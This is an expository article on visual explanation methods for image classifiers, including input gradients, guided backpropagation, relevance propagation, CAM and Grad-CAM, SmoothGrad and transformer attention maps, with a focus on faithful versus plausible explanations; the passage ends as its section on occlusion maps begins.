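# Visual explanations of image classifiers, and training that aims to make their features easier to interpret

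## What an image classifier computes and what a saliency map claims about it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "horse", "cow" or "fire hydrant". The most accurate classifiers today are deep neural networks, whose millions of numerical settings come from training on labelled pictures rather than from a programmer's description of each object. These networks give no reason for the label they return. A doctor who submits a scan gets back only a label, such as "malignant", and a confidence figure.

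Researchers have tried two remedies, both based on the same few calculations. The first leaves the trained classifier unchanged and computes a saliency map, a picture that colours the pixels supposedly responsible for the label. The second changes the training so that the evidence the classifier uses is easier to inspect or closer to what its makers intended.

### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph of a horse, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, is stored as 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. A convolutional network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. The first layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The network slides each filter across the picture, computes a weighted sum of the pixels underneath at every position, and typically sets negative sums to zero. The results form a grid called a feature map, with high values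 wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of brown. The next layer's filters run over these feature maps in the same way. Each value depends on a neighbourhood in the layer before it, so a value in a late layer depends on a large part of the photograph and may respond to something as specific as a mane. A single neuron or channel in the network is called a unit.

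Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) described a typical early network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Its first layer had 64 filters and the next four had 256 each. Fully connected layers followed, in which every output depends on every input, and the last produced 1,000 scores, one per class. They trained the network on 1.2 million images. Its first choice was wrong on 39.7% of the validation images, slightly better than an earlier network of similar design. Current classifiers are far more accurate, but they still end in a row of raw class scores.

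Those raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose there are only three classes, and the photograph gets a logit of 8 for "horse", 6 for "cow" and 3 for "zebra". The probabilities are then 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. If only the cow logit changes, from 6 to 4, the horse probability rises to 97.6%, even though the horse logit is still 8. An explanation of the logit can therefore differ from an explanation of the probability, even for the same class and photograph.

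To compute its logits, a vision transformer cuts the image into patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a mechanism called self-attention lets each token take in a weighted mixture of information from all the others, however far apart they are. A convolutional filter combines only nearby values, so each position in a feature map still corresponds to a region of the image. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, point out that a transformer does not guarantee this correspondence, and that some of its layers may keep little spatial order. This matters for any method that maps activations from a late layer back onto the image.

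### Training and the input gradient

Training starts from random weights. The training program runs labelled photographs through the network and scores each output with a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. For the horse at 87.6%, the loss is 0.13. If the correct label had been "cow", at 11.8%, it would have been 2.13. Backpropagation then works backwards from the loss through the layers to calculate how quickly the loss would change with each weight. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

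The loss depends on nothing about the photograph's content except the label. If something in the background predicts "horse" in the training pictures, relying on it lowers the loss just as well as relying on the animal. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task is called a shortcut.

Backpropagation can also run all the way down to the pixels. Hold the weights fixed, start from the logit of one class instead of the loss, and the procedure yields the input gradient: the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues motivated its use as an explanation with the simplest possible classifier, a linear one, whose score for an image $I$ is

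$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

In this case the size of each weight in $w_c$ shows how much the corresponding pixel matters, and the same weights apply to every image. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given photograph $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the input gradient at $I_0$:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

To draw a map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of the gradient and kept the largest across each pixel's three colour channels. This takes one backward pass and needs no labels showing where the object is. They expected the high-scoring pixels to lie on the object, which assumes that the classifier relies on the object rather than on a shortcut elsewhere in the image.

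### What the word "saliency" covers

A saliency map is an image-sized map that scores how much each pixel or region contributed to a classifier's output. An attribution method computes such a map from a model and an input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it as a function $\phi(f, x)$ of the model $f$ and the input $x$ that returns one number for each input feature, distributing credit or blame for a single prediction. Most of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a trained model without changing it. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, contrast this with building interpretability into the model's structure.

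In vision science, "saliency map" instead means a map of where people's eyes land first. Some neural networks predict such maps, and *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) studies the representations they learn. The two senses are easy to confuse because both kinds of map often highlight the same bright, isolated object.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a mammography study, uses this overlap as a control. It includes a map made without a classifier, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the image from a slightly blurred one and keeping only the positive values. This leaves small spots that stand out from their surroundings. If the saliency maps do worse in one group of patients than in another, and this crude map shows an equally large gap, the images alone could explain it.

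Even within the machine-learning sense, "contributed" needs pinning down. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) has a small example with two inputs and the output

$$F(X_1, X_2) = \sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$$

At $X_1 = X_2 = 0$ the output is 1. Slightly changing $X_1$ changes the output and slightly changing $X_2$ does not, so only $X_1$ matters according to the gradient. However, the sine term in $X_1$ is 0 and the cosine term in $X_2$ is 1, so the entire output comes from $X_2$. Montavon and colleagues draw the same distinction for a car detector. The gradient shows what would make the image more or less a car, while someone looking at the map usually wants to know what makes it a car.

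Crediting $X_2$ with the full value of the cosine term also involves a hidden assumption, that the input should be compared with one where the term is zero, such as $X_2 = \pi/2$. If the comparison point is $X_2 = 0$ instead, the input has not changed and $X_2$ contributes nothing. For images, the comparison point is a baseline image, often black or blurred, that stands for missing information. Sarpong and Commey list the baseline as one of five choices that may lie behind an attribution, and they conclude that no method is free of assumptions. Two maps of the same prediction can therefore differ even when both are computed correctly.

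*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that attribution indicates which inputs matter for a prediction but not necessarily how the model processes them. No choice of baseline removes this limit. A map with a bright patch on the horse's head does not show whether the network responded to the ears, the bridle or the colour.

### Different questions about one photograph

"Why did the classifier choose this label?" can mean several things. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) separates "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and both from the broader "Why dog?". Fur texture might be a good explanation for choosing husky over shih-tzu but a poor one for choosing dog over cat. Most attribution methods address only "Why husky?", so a viewer who has the comparison with shih-tzu in mind will misread the result.

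The arithmetic of softmax offers one way to get the comparison. Wang and Wang proposed in 2022 to start the backward pass from the probability of the class instead of its logit. Up to a constant factor, the gradient map for class $t$ then becomes

$$\phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \phi^s$$

where $\phi^t$ is the ordinary map for the class, $\phi^s$ is the map for each rival, and the weight $\alpha_s$ is the rival's share of the probability that did not go to $t$. Evidence that supports the class and its closest rival equally cancels out.

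Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiments with a network trained to tell bird species apart, on photographs where the runner-up species had a probability above 10%. The ordinary maps for the top two species looked much alike and differed mostly in intensity, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary. The researchers also measured the difference using Grad-CAM, which builds its map from a late layer's feature maps. Counting only the top two species, the runner-up had on average 29% of the probability. When they blurred everything except the regions that the ordinary map scored as positive for the runner-up, the runner-up's share rose to 46%. With the contrastive map, it rose to 76%. So the ordinary map was picking out a good deal of evidence that the two species share, which makes it a fair explanation of why the network chose a species but a weak explanation of why it chose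 that species over the other.

An explanation can also show what would have to change in an image for the classifier to change its label. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compares a photograph that a network labelled "crested auklet" with one it labelled "red-faced cormorant". The method searches for the fewest regions it must copy from the cormorant into the auklet to change the label, and it copies them in the network's feature maps rather than in the pixels. An ordinary attribution might mark the crown, neck and beak, including features the two birds share, but this search singled out the beak.

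Other methods edit the picture itself. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) describes edits that change the classifier's output from jay to bulbul while leaving everything outside a chosen region untouched. If the label changes after an edit confined to the head, that edit caused the change. This is stronger evidence than a heat map provides, but it shows only that one particular edit was enough, and other edits might have worked as well.

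### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Suppose most of the horse pictures in a training set came from one photo agency, which stamps a watermark in the corner. The classifier learns to recognise horses by the watermark, as a real classifier did in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). It correctly labels a new agency photograph "horse". One attribution method then produces a map with a bright patch on the watermark, while another produces a map that outlines the horse.

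The map that highlights the watermark is faithful because it identifies what the model uses. It is also implausible, since a person would not normally point to the corner of a photograph to explain why it shows a horse. The map that highlights the horse is plausible because it matches what people expect, but it is unfaithful, and it does more harm because it hides the model's defect from anyone who consults it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

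A map that marks both the horse and the watermark also fails under the definition in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which requires a faithful explanation to identify all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Few maps will meet that standard exactly. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and they argue for asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

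People cannot tell whether a saliency map is faithful to the model by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge an explanation's faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Maps are also commonly compared with regions that people have marked, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also considers a measure of plausibility.

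An explanation can also help people at their task without accurately describing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when the prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

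A test of faithfulness has to intervene on the model or its input. To test whether its map is faithful, the mammography study removes the map's highest-scoring pixels first in one run and its lowest-scoring pixels first in another, then compares how far the classifier's score falls. To test whether the classifier relies on the lesion, it fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and checks whether the score falls further than it does for regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The watermark classifier's map is faithful, so it would do well on the equivalent of the pixel-removal test, but the classifier would do badly on the equivalent of the lesion test because it relies on the wrong region.

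### Three meanings of "more interpretable features"

Papers that propose new training often promise features that are more interpretable, and the phrase can mean at least three things.

Interpretable features can mean units that people can name. The usual evidence is that a channel responds to one thing, such as wheels or grass, and little else. Network dissection checks this by running 63,305 images with pixel-by-pixel labels through a trained network and comparing each unit's activations with the labels. A unit's match with "horse" is not by itself evidence that the horse logit depends on that unit.

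Interpretability can mean that people can read the maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports a study in which 65 graduate students rated gradient maps from three differently trained versions of a classifier, without knowing which was which. They scored whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether it led them to trust the classification. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, these ratings measure plausibility. They matter if people are going to use the maps, but a misleading map can still score highly.

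It can also mean that the classifier relies on the intended regions, such as the lesion or the horse. A researcher can test this claim about behaviour without a saliency map, by altering those regions and observing how the score changes.

None of the three guarantees another. The watermark classifier might contain a unit that responds only to the agency's lettering, and its gradient map might show that lettering clearly, even though the classifier does not use the horse at all. A second classifier might depend only on the horse and still produce a gradient map that looks like static.

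## Saliency maps from gradients and feature maps, from 2013

Gradient maps often look like static, and much of the work that followed the 2013 paper by Simonyan and colleagues tried to get a cleaner picture from the same trained network. Some researchers changed how the signal travels from a class score back to the pixels. Others built the map from the feature maps of a late layer, which respond to more specific things than edges. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a thesis on explaining vision models, Fel (2024) sorts attribution methods into gradient-based, internal and black-box ones. Black-box methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. Occlusion, for example, covers parts of the picture and records the change in the score.

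### The input gradient as an object locator

Besides the linear approximation, Simonyan and colleagues gave a second interpretation of the input gradient, in which the pixels with the largest gradient values are those that need to change the least to move the class score the most. Although this definition doesn't involve objects, they tested the maps by how well they located objects in the 2013 edition of ILSVRC, an annual image-recognition contest with 1,000 classes.

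To turn a saliency map into a bounding box, they took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background's. A standard segmentation algorithm then used these colours to separate foreground from background, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece of foreground. The error rate was 46.4% when the method was allowed boxes for its five best guesses. The winning entry, which was not restricted to image labels, had an error rate of 29.9%.

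This was a respectable score for a method trained without bounding boxes, but it depended partly on the segmentation. Simonyan and colleagues included that step because the gradient might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a face, and colour could extend the region to the rest. The contest also measured agreement with boxes that people had drawn, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

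### Three rules for going back through a ReLU

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, sets negative sums to zero. The input gradient and the two methods most similar to it differ only in how they handle this operation.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in a photograph had excited a particular unit. Their deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, starts from an ordinary forward pass. It keeps one activation in the chosen layer, sets the others in that layer to zero, and runs the layers in reverse:

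1. Unpooling. Many networks shrink their feature maps by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The deconvnet records where each maximum was (these records are the "switches") and puts the value back there.
2. Rectification. It sets the negative values in the reconstruction to zero.
3. Filtering. It applies the layer's own filters, flipped horizontally and vertically.

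Repeating this down to the pixels produces something like a fragment of the original photograph. The photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer feature map had little in common in the foreground, and the reconstructions showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also used this method to find faults in an earlier network. After seeing pictures of its first two layers, they shrank its first filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them in smaller steps, which improved its accuracy.

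Simonyan and colleagues then worked out how the deconvnet relates to the gradient. Its flipped filters and max-pooling switches carry the signal back just as backpropagation does, so the two methods differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation lets the signal through wherever the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass, while the deconvnet ignores that input and lets the signal through wherever the signal itself is positive.

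Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, built a network without max-pooling. It therefore had no switches, and the deconvnet failed to produce recognisable structure for its higher layers. Their guided backpropagation combines the two conditions. It blocks the signal if either the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass ($x$ in the table) or the signal coming back from the layer above ($R$) is negative.

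| Method | Condition for passing $R$ | $x=2,\ R=5$ | $x=-1,\ R=5$ | $x=3,\ R=-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | $x>0$ | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| Deconvnet | $R>0$ | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | $x>0$ and $R>0$ | 5 | 0 | 0 |

All three methods need one forward and one backward pass. In the middle case, the deconvnet sends a signal through a unit that was inactive for this photograph. In the last case, guided backpropagation discards a negative signal, which belongs to a neuron whose activity lowers the score. The resulting map is sharper, and the method worked equally well with and without pooling switches. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) compared guided backpropagation with the plain gradient on a later network and described the improvement as slight, with fewer pixels getting high scores.

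The drawback is that a pixel's brightness no longer represents a rate of change. Springenberg and colleagues themselves call the result an "imputed" version of the gradient, not a true one.

The sharper maps also depended very little on the class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, computed guided backpropagation maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" on a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the two maps were nearly identical. They then took photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, made a map for one of them, and asked 43 crowd workers which of the two it depicted. Workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 53% with the deconvnet, where guessing would give 50%. Tests in 2018 revealed a worse problem, which was that scrambling the trained weights hardly changed guided backpropagation's maps.

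### Relevance that adds up to the score

The signals in the table do not add up to the class score, so they cannot show how much of it a region supplied. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, made adding up the central requirement. In their method each neuron has a relevance $R$, and the total must be the same in every layer, from the output $f(x)$ down to the pixels:

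$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_{j} R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_{i} R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_{d} R_d^{(1)}$$

The procedure begins by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to the score. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed on the forward pass. If neuron $i$ has activation $x_i$ and a weight $w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, and with $z_j$ as the total input to $j$, including its bias (a fixed number added to the sum),

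$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

A neuron in the lower layer adds up all the shares it receives. This takes one forward pass and one sweep back.

If a neuron with a relevance of 4 and no bias received contributions of 6 and −2 from its two inputs, those inputs get relevances of 6 and −2. These still total 4, and the negative value marks evidence against the class. The relevances come closer than the gradient to showing why the classifier labels the picture a horse.

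The rule breaks down when contributions nearly cancel. With 6 and −5.9, the total input is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into 60 and −59. The sum is still right, but the individual numbers are useless. Bach and colleagues offer two repairs. The first adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the inputs get about 5.45 and −5.36, and roughly nine tenths of the relevance disappears. The second shares out the positive and negative contributions separately:

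$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, the same inputs get 2 and −1, so no relevance is lost. Biases also absorb relevance in both versions, so relevance is conserved only approximately in most real networks unless the user redistributes the biases' share.

An explanation can satisfy conservation without being sensible, as Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample. If a linear classifier's score is divided in proportion to the absolute size of each term, the shares add up correctly, but every pixel gets the same sign as the prediction, so none can count against it. Users therefore have to choose a rule on other grounds, and two laboratories that both report "relevance propagation" can mean rather different maps. In practice, users often combine several rules.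 *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a 2020 pathology paper, used the $\varepsilon$ rule in the fully connected layer and the $\alpha\beta$ rule in the convolutional ones.

The method needs no derivatives, so it also works on classifiers that are not neural networks. Bach and colleagues applied it to one such classifier, trained to distinguish image tiles containing a polygon from tiles that were empty or contained only circles. Areas near polygons received positive scores, areas near circles weakly negative scores, and empty areas scores close to zero. The scores extended beyond the shapes' outlines because the classifier's local features were up to 36 pixels wide. These results are encouraging, although Bach and colleagues judged them by eye.

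### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, avoided the backward pass by changing the network. They removed the fully connected layers at the end, reduced each of the last feature maps to a single number by averaging over its positions (global average pooling), and computed each logit as a weighted sum of those numbers. The class activation map, or CAM, applies the same weights to the feature maps before pooling:

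$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

Here $f_k(x,y)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at one position, and $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$. If the pooling step uses a sum, which differs from the average only by a constant factor, the values of the map add up exactly to the logit. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below.

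However, it is exact only from the last feature maps onward. It doesn't explain how the pixels produced those maps, and projecting a cell back onto the photograph assumes that the cell mostly reflects the pixels beneath it.

The changes to the network also reduced its accuracy. VGGnet's first guess was wrong 33.4% of the time, up from 31.2%. For AlexNet, an older design, the error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and Zhou and colleagues had to add two convolutional layers to reduce the error to 44.9%. But the modified networks located objects better. With five guesses, a modified GoogLeNet had a localisation error of 43.0%, compared with 50.6% for the input gradient on the original GoogLeNet.

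Two further comparisons show how much the map depends on the network's design. The unmodified GoogLeNet, which already ended in average pooling, classified better than the modified version but located objects worse, with a localization error of 49.3%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its coarser grid, which was 7 by 7 instead of 14 by 14. Replacing average pooling with max pooling in the modified network gave an error of 45.3%. They argue that average pooling rewards a network for finding all the parts of an object, while max pooling rewards it for finding just one. If so, the network with average pooling had learned to use more of the object, and its better map was partly an effect of training.

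### Grad-CAM by hand

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted class activation maps without rebuilding and retraining the network. Their method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping or Grad-CAM, gets the weights from a backward pass that stops at the last convolutional layer. For class $c$ with logit $y^c$, feature maps $A^k$ and $Z$ positions in each map,

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

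Take a network whose last layer has just two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The backward pass gives four gradients for each map. Say those for the first are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, with an average of 0.5, and those for the second average −0.25. These averages are the weights. The weighted sum and the final map are

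$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only the top-left cell remains. Stretched over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it becomes a bright blob in the top-left quarter.

The bottom-right cell counted against the class as strongly as the top-left cell counted for it, but the map doesn't show this. Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture, and because localisation got worse without it. This makes sense for finding the object, but the missing cell may be more interesting to someone who wants to know why the classifier wasn't more confident. They also offer a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients to highlight the regions whose removal would make the network more confident.

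Averaging the gradients also loses information. Suppose the four gradients for the first map had been −0.4 in the top-left cell and 0.8 in the other three. The average is still 0.5, so Grad-CAM still marks the top-left cell as support, although a stronger activation there would lower the score. HiResCAM, a later variant, instead multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which would give this cell −0.4. Other later methods also change the weights. Grad-CAM++ weights positions separately so that it can highlight several dogs in a picture instead of only one. LayerCAM uses the positive gradient at each position, so it can use earlier layers, which have finer grids.

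If a network ends in average pooling, the gradient of the logit is the same at every position of a feature map, and Grad-CAM's weights equal CAM's up to a constant factor. In other networks, Grad-CAM's weights are a linear approximation to the layers after the feature maps.

A Grad-CAM map is coarse because it has only one value for each cell of the feature map. In VGG, the network that Selvaraju and colleagues used most, the feature map is 14 by 14, which gives 196 values for 50,176 pixels. Each cell stands for a square 16 pixels wide, and interpolation smooths the edges of the squares without adding information. A cell's value also depends on pixels well outside its square. Using an earlier layer makes the grid finer, but the maps then discriminate less well between classes.

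To recover the detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the stretched map by the output of guided backpropagation. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, shows the stripes and pointed ears for "tiger cat", and it raised the crowd workers' accuracy from 44% to 61%. But the stripes come from guided backpropagation, which produced much the same lines for the dog. Grad-CAM only determines which of those lines remain, so seeing the stripes is weak evidence that they affected the classification.

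Plain Grad-CAM has better support. Its localisation error with one guess was 56.5% on an unmodified VGG, compared with 57.2% for CAM on the rebuilt version and 61.1% for the input gradient. To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs and compared the resulting changes in score with each method's maps. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the existing methods, and the ranking supports this, although a correlation of 0.254 is low in absolute terms.

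The method also helped the researchers find a fault in a classifier they had trained on web images of doctors and nurses, which was right on only 82% of a more balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, while keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

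Selvaraju and colleagues also altered the cat-and-dog photograph imperceptibly until the network classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still highlighted the cat and the dog. They present this as robustness, but it also shows that the map can outline a cat neatly when the network gives "cat" a probability of about $10^{-16}$, so the map can't be used to confirm the prediction.

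### Why input gradients look noisy

In a noisy gradient map, neighbouring pixels get very different scores for no visible reason. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) gives two causes. The derivative of the class score can fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images, and a feature with a large overall effect can have a tiny derivative once it has saturated, meaning that more of it no longer raises the score. The derivative fluctuates because a small change to the image switches some ReLUs on or off, and each switch changes the derivative abruptly. Saturation makes the map look noisier because the pixels that matter turn dark, which makes the fluctuations stand out.

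A function of one pixel is enough to show the first effect:

$$S(x) = x + 0.05 \sin(100x)$$

The score rises steadily with $x$, and the sine term never changes it by more than 0.05. But the score's slope is $1 + 5\cos(100x)$, which varies between −4 and 6, so a map based on the slope at a single value of $x$ mostly reflects the sine term.

*SmoothGrad* (2017), by Smilkov and colleagues, averages the wiggle away. It makes $n$ copies of the photograph $I$ and adds different random noise to each, from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. It then computes the usual map $M$ for every copy and takes the mean. With $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$ as the noise,

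$$\text{smoothed map} = \frac{M(I+\epsilon_1) + M(I+\epsilon_2) + \dots + M(I+\epsilon_n)}{n}$$

In the one-pixel example, averaging over many copies with noise of $\sigma = 0.03$ would bring the slope to between about 0.94 and 1.06. Fifty copies take fifty backward passes. The same averaging works with other gradient methods, and the paper reports more coherent pictures from combining SmoothGrad with guided backpropagation and with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image.

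Whether a smoother map is a better explanation depends on what the reader wants to know. The fluctuations in the gradient reflect how the network really responds to tiny changes, while SmoothGrad reports the average response in a neighbourhood of the photograph. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accepts a small loss of local precision in exchange for a much clearer picture. It also describes the smoothed maps as better aligned with human expectations, which is a claim about their plausibility.

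The amount of noise also needs to be chosen carefully. Pixel values have a fixed range, and noise can push a nearly black or nearly white pixel outside it, to a value no real photograph could have. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise left in SmoothGrad's maps to such samples and puts their share as high as 12.62%. The textbook's version keeps every noisy copy within the valid range, so the problem may be worse in some implementations than in others.

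*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) divides the remedies for noisy gradients into those that add noise and those that alter backpropagation. The first group includes NoiseGrad, which perturbs the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad, which perturbs both. All of these methods work on a network that is already trained. *SmoothGrad* also found that training networks on noisy images made their gradient maps cleaner even without averaging, and that averaging improved the maps further, so at least some of the noise in the maps comes from how the classifier is trained.

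### Attention maps and vision transformers

A vision transformer mixes its tokens using attention weights, which are a new candidate for a saliency map. For each token in a layer, the weights sum to 1. One extra token, the class token, usually collects the information the network uses to compute its logits. The simplest map shows the class token's attention to each patch in the last layer, and it requires no computation beyond the forward pass.

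By the last layer, however, the token at a patch's position contains material from many other patches. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to follow this mixing through all $L$ layers. It averages each layer's attention matrix $A_l$ with the identity matrix $I$, because each layer also carries every token forward unchanged, and multiplies the results:

$$\tilde{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \tilde{A}_L \cdots \tilde{A}_2 \tilde{A}_1$$

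In an example with two layers and two patches, patch 1 attends only to patch 2 in the first layer, and the class token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the class token attends only to patch 1. Last-layer attention assigns all the weight to patch 1. Rollout assigns 0.5 to the class token and 0.25 to each patch, because half of what patch 1 passes on came from patch 2.

Neither map is class-specific. The attention weights are computed in the forward pass and don't depend on which logit is being explained, so the map is the same for "horse" and "cow". The weights also measure only how much information passes from one token to another, not what that information is or how later layers use it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes rollout as empirically motivated and without theoretical justification.

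In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced a method that, unlike rollout, explains a chosen class. It propagates relevance from that class's logit to every attention matrix, multiplies it cell by cell with the logit's gradient, discards the negative products and averages over the layer's parallel attention matrices. It then adds the identity matrix and multiplies the results across layers, much as rollout does. AttnLRP, from 2024, propagates relevance to the input. This required new rules because the original LRP rules are designed for neurons that add up separate contributions, whereas attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. AttnLRP is also class-specific, since it starts from a chosen output, and it takes about as long as one backward pass.

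Grad-CAM also works on transformers if one treats the patch tokens as the cells of a feature map. It remains in common use a decade after its publication. The 2025 bird-species experiments by Eriksson and colleagues relied partly on it, and in 2026 *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared it with six other methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. The other six were last-layer attention, attention rollout, HiResCAM and three methods that weight attention by class gradients (Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR). The list does not name AttnLRP, the method of Chefer and colleagues, or the plain input gradient. The selection gives some idea of what researchers now consider worth comparing on a transformer, though one medical study does not establish a standard.

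The study removed patches from the scans, starting with the highest-scoring, and averaged the classifier's confidence over the whole process. A lower average means that the map ranked the influential patches higher. For a fair comparison, the study also made a version of each gradient-based method without class information, by averaging the maps for all three diagnoses.

| Method | For the chosen class | Averaged over classes, or never class-specific |
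|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| GMAR (one of two versions) | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM tied for first place when it was given the diagnosis to explain, but did little better than a random order without it. Most of its lead over raw attention seems to come from having that class, though the averaged versions, which don't use the class, also replaced the ReLU with absolute gradients, and this may account for some of the drop. The class made almost no difference for Grad-SAM and GMAR, even though both use class gradients. HiResCAM, which was meant to correct Grad-CAM's averaging, did worse than Grad-CAM. The classifier got only 57% of the test scans right, and the ranking may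 not hold for a more accurate one.

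## Saliency maps from perturbation and from axioms, from 2016

A researcher who can run a classifier but can't inspect its internals has no gradients or feature maps, but can still hide part of a photograph and measure how the class score changes. Zeiler and Fergus did this in their 2013 paper by sliding a grey square across the picture and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. The resulting occlusion map shows where the probability fell furthest. Its values are easy to interpret. If covering a horse's head lowers the horse logit from 8 to 5, the head contributed 3 points, at least while the rest of the photograph was visible.

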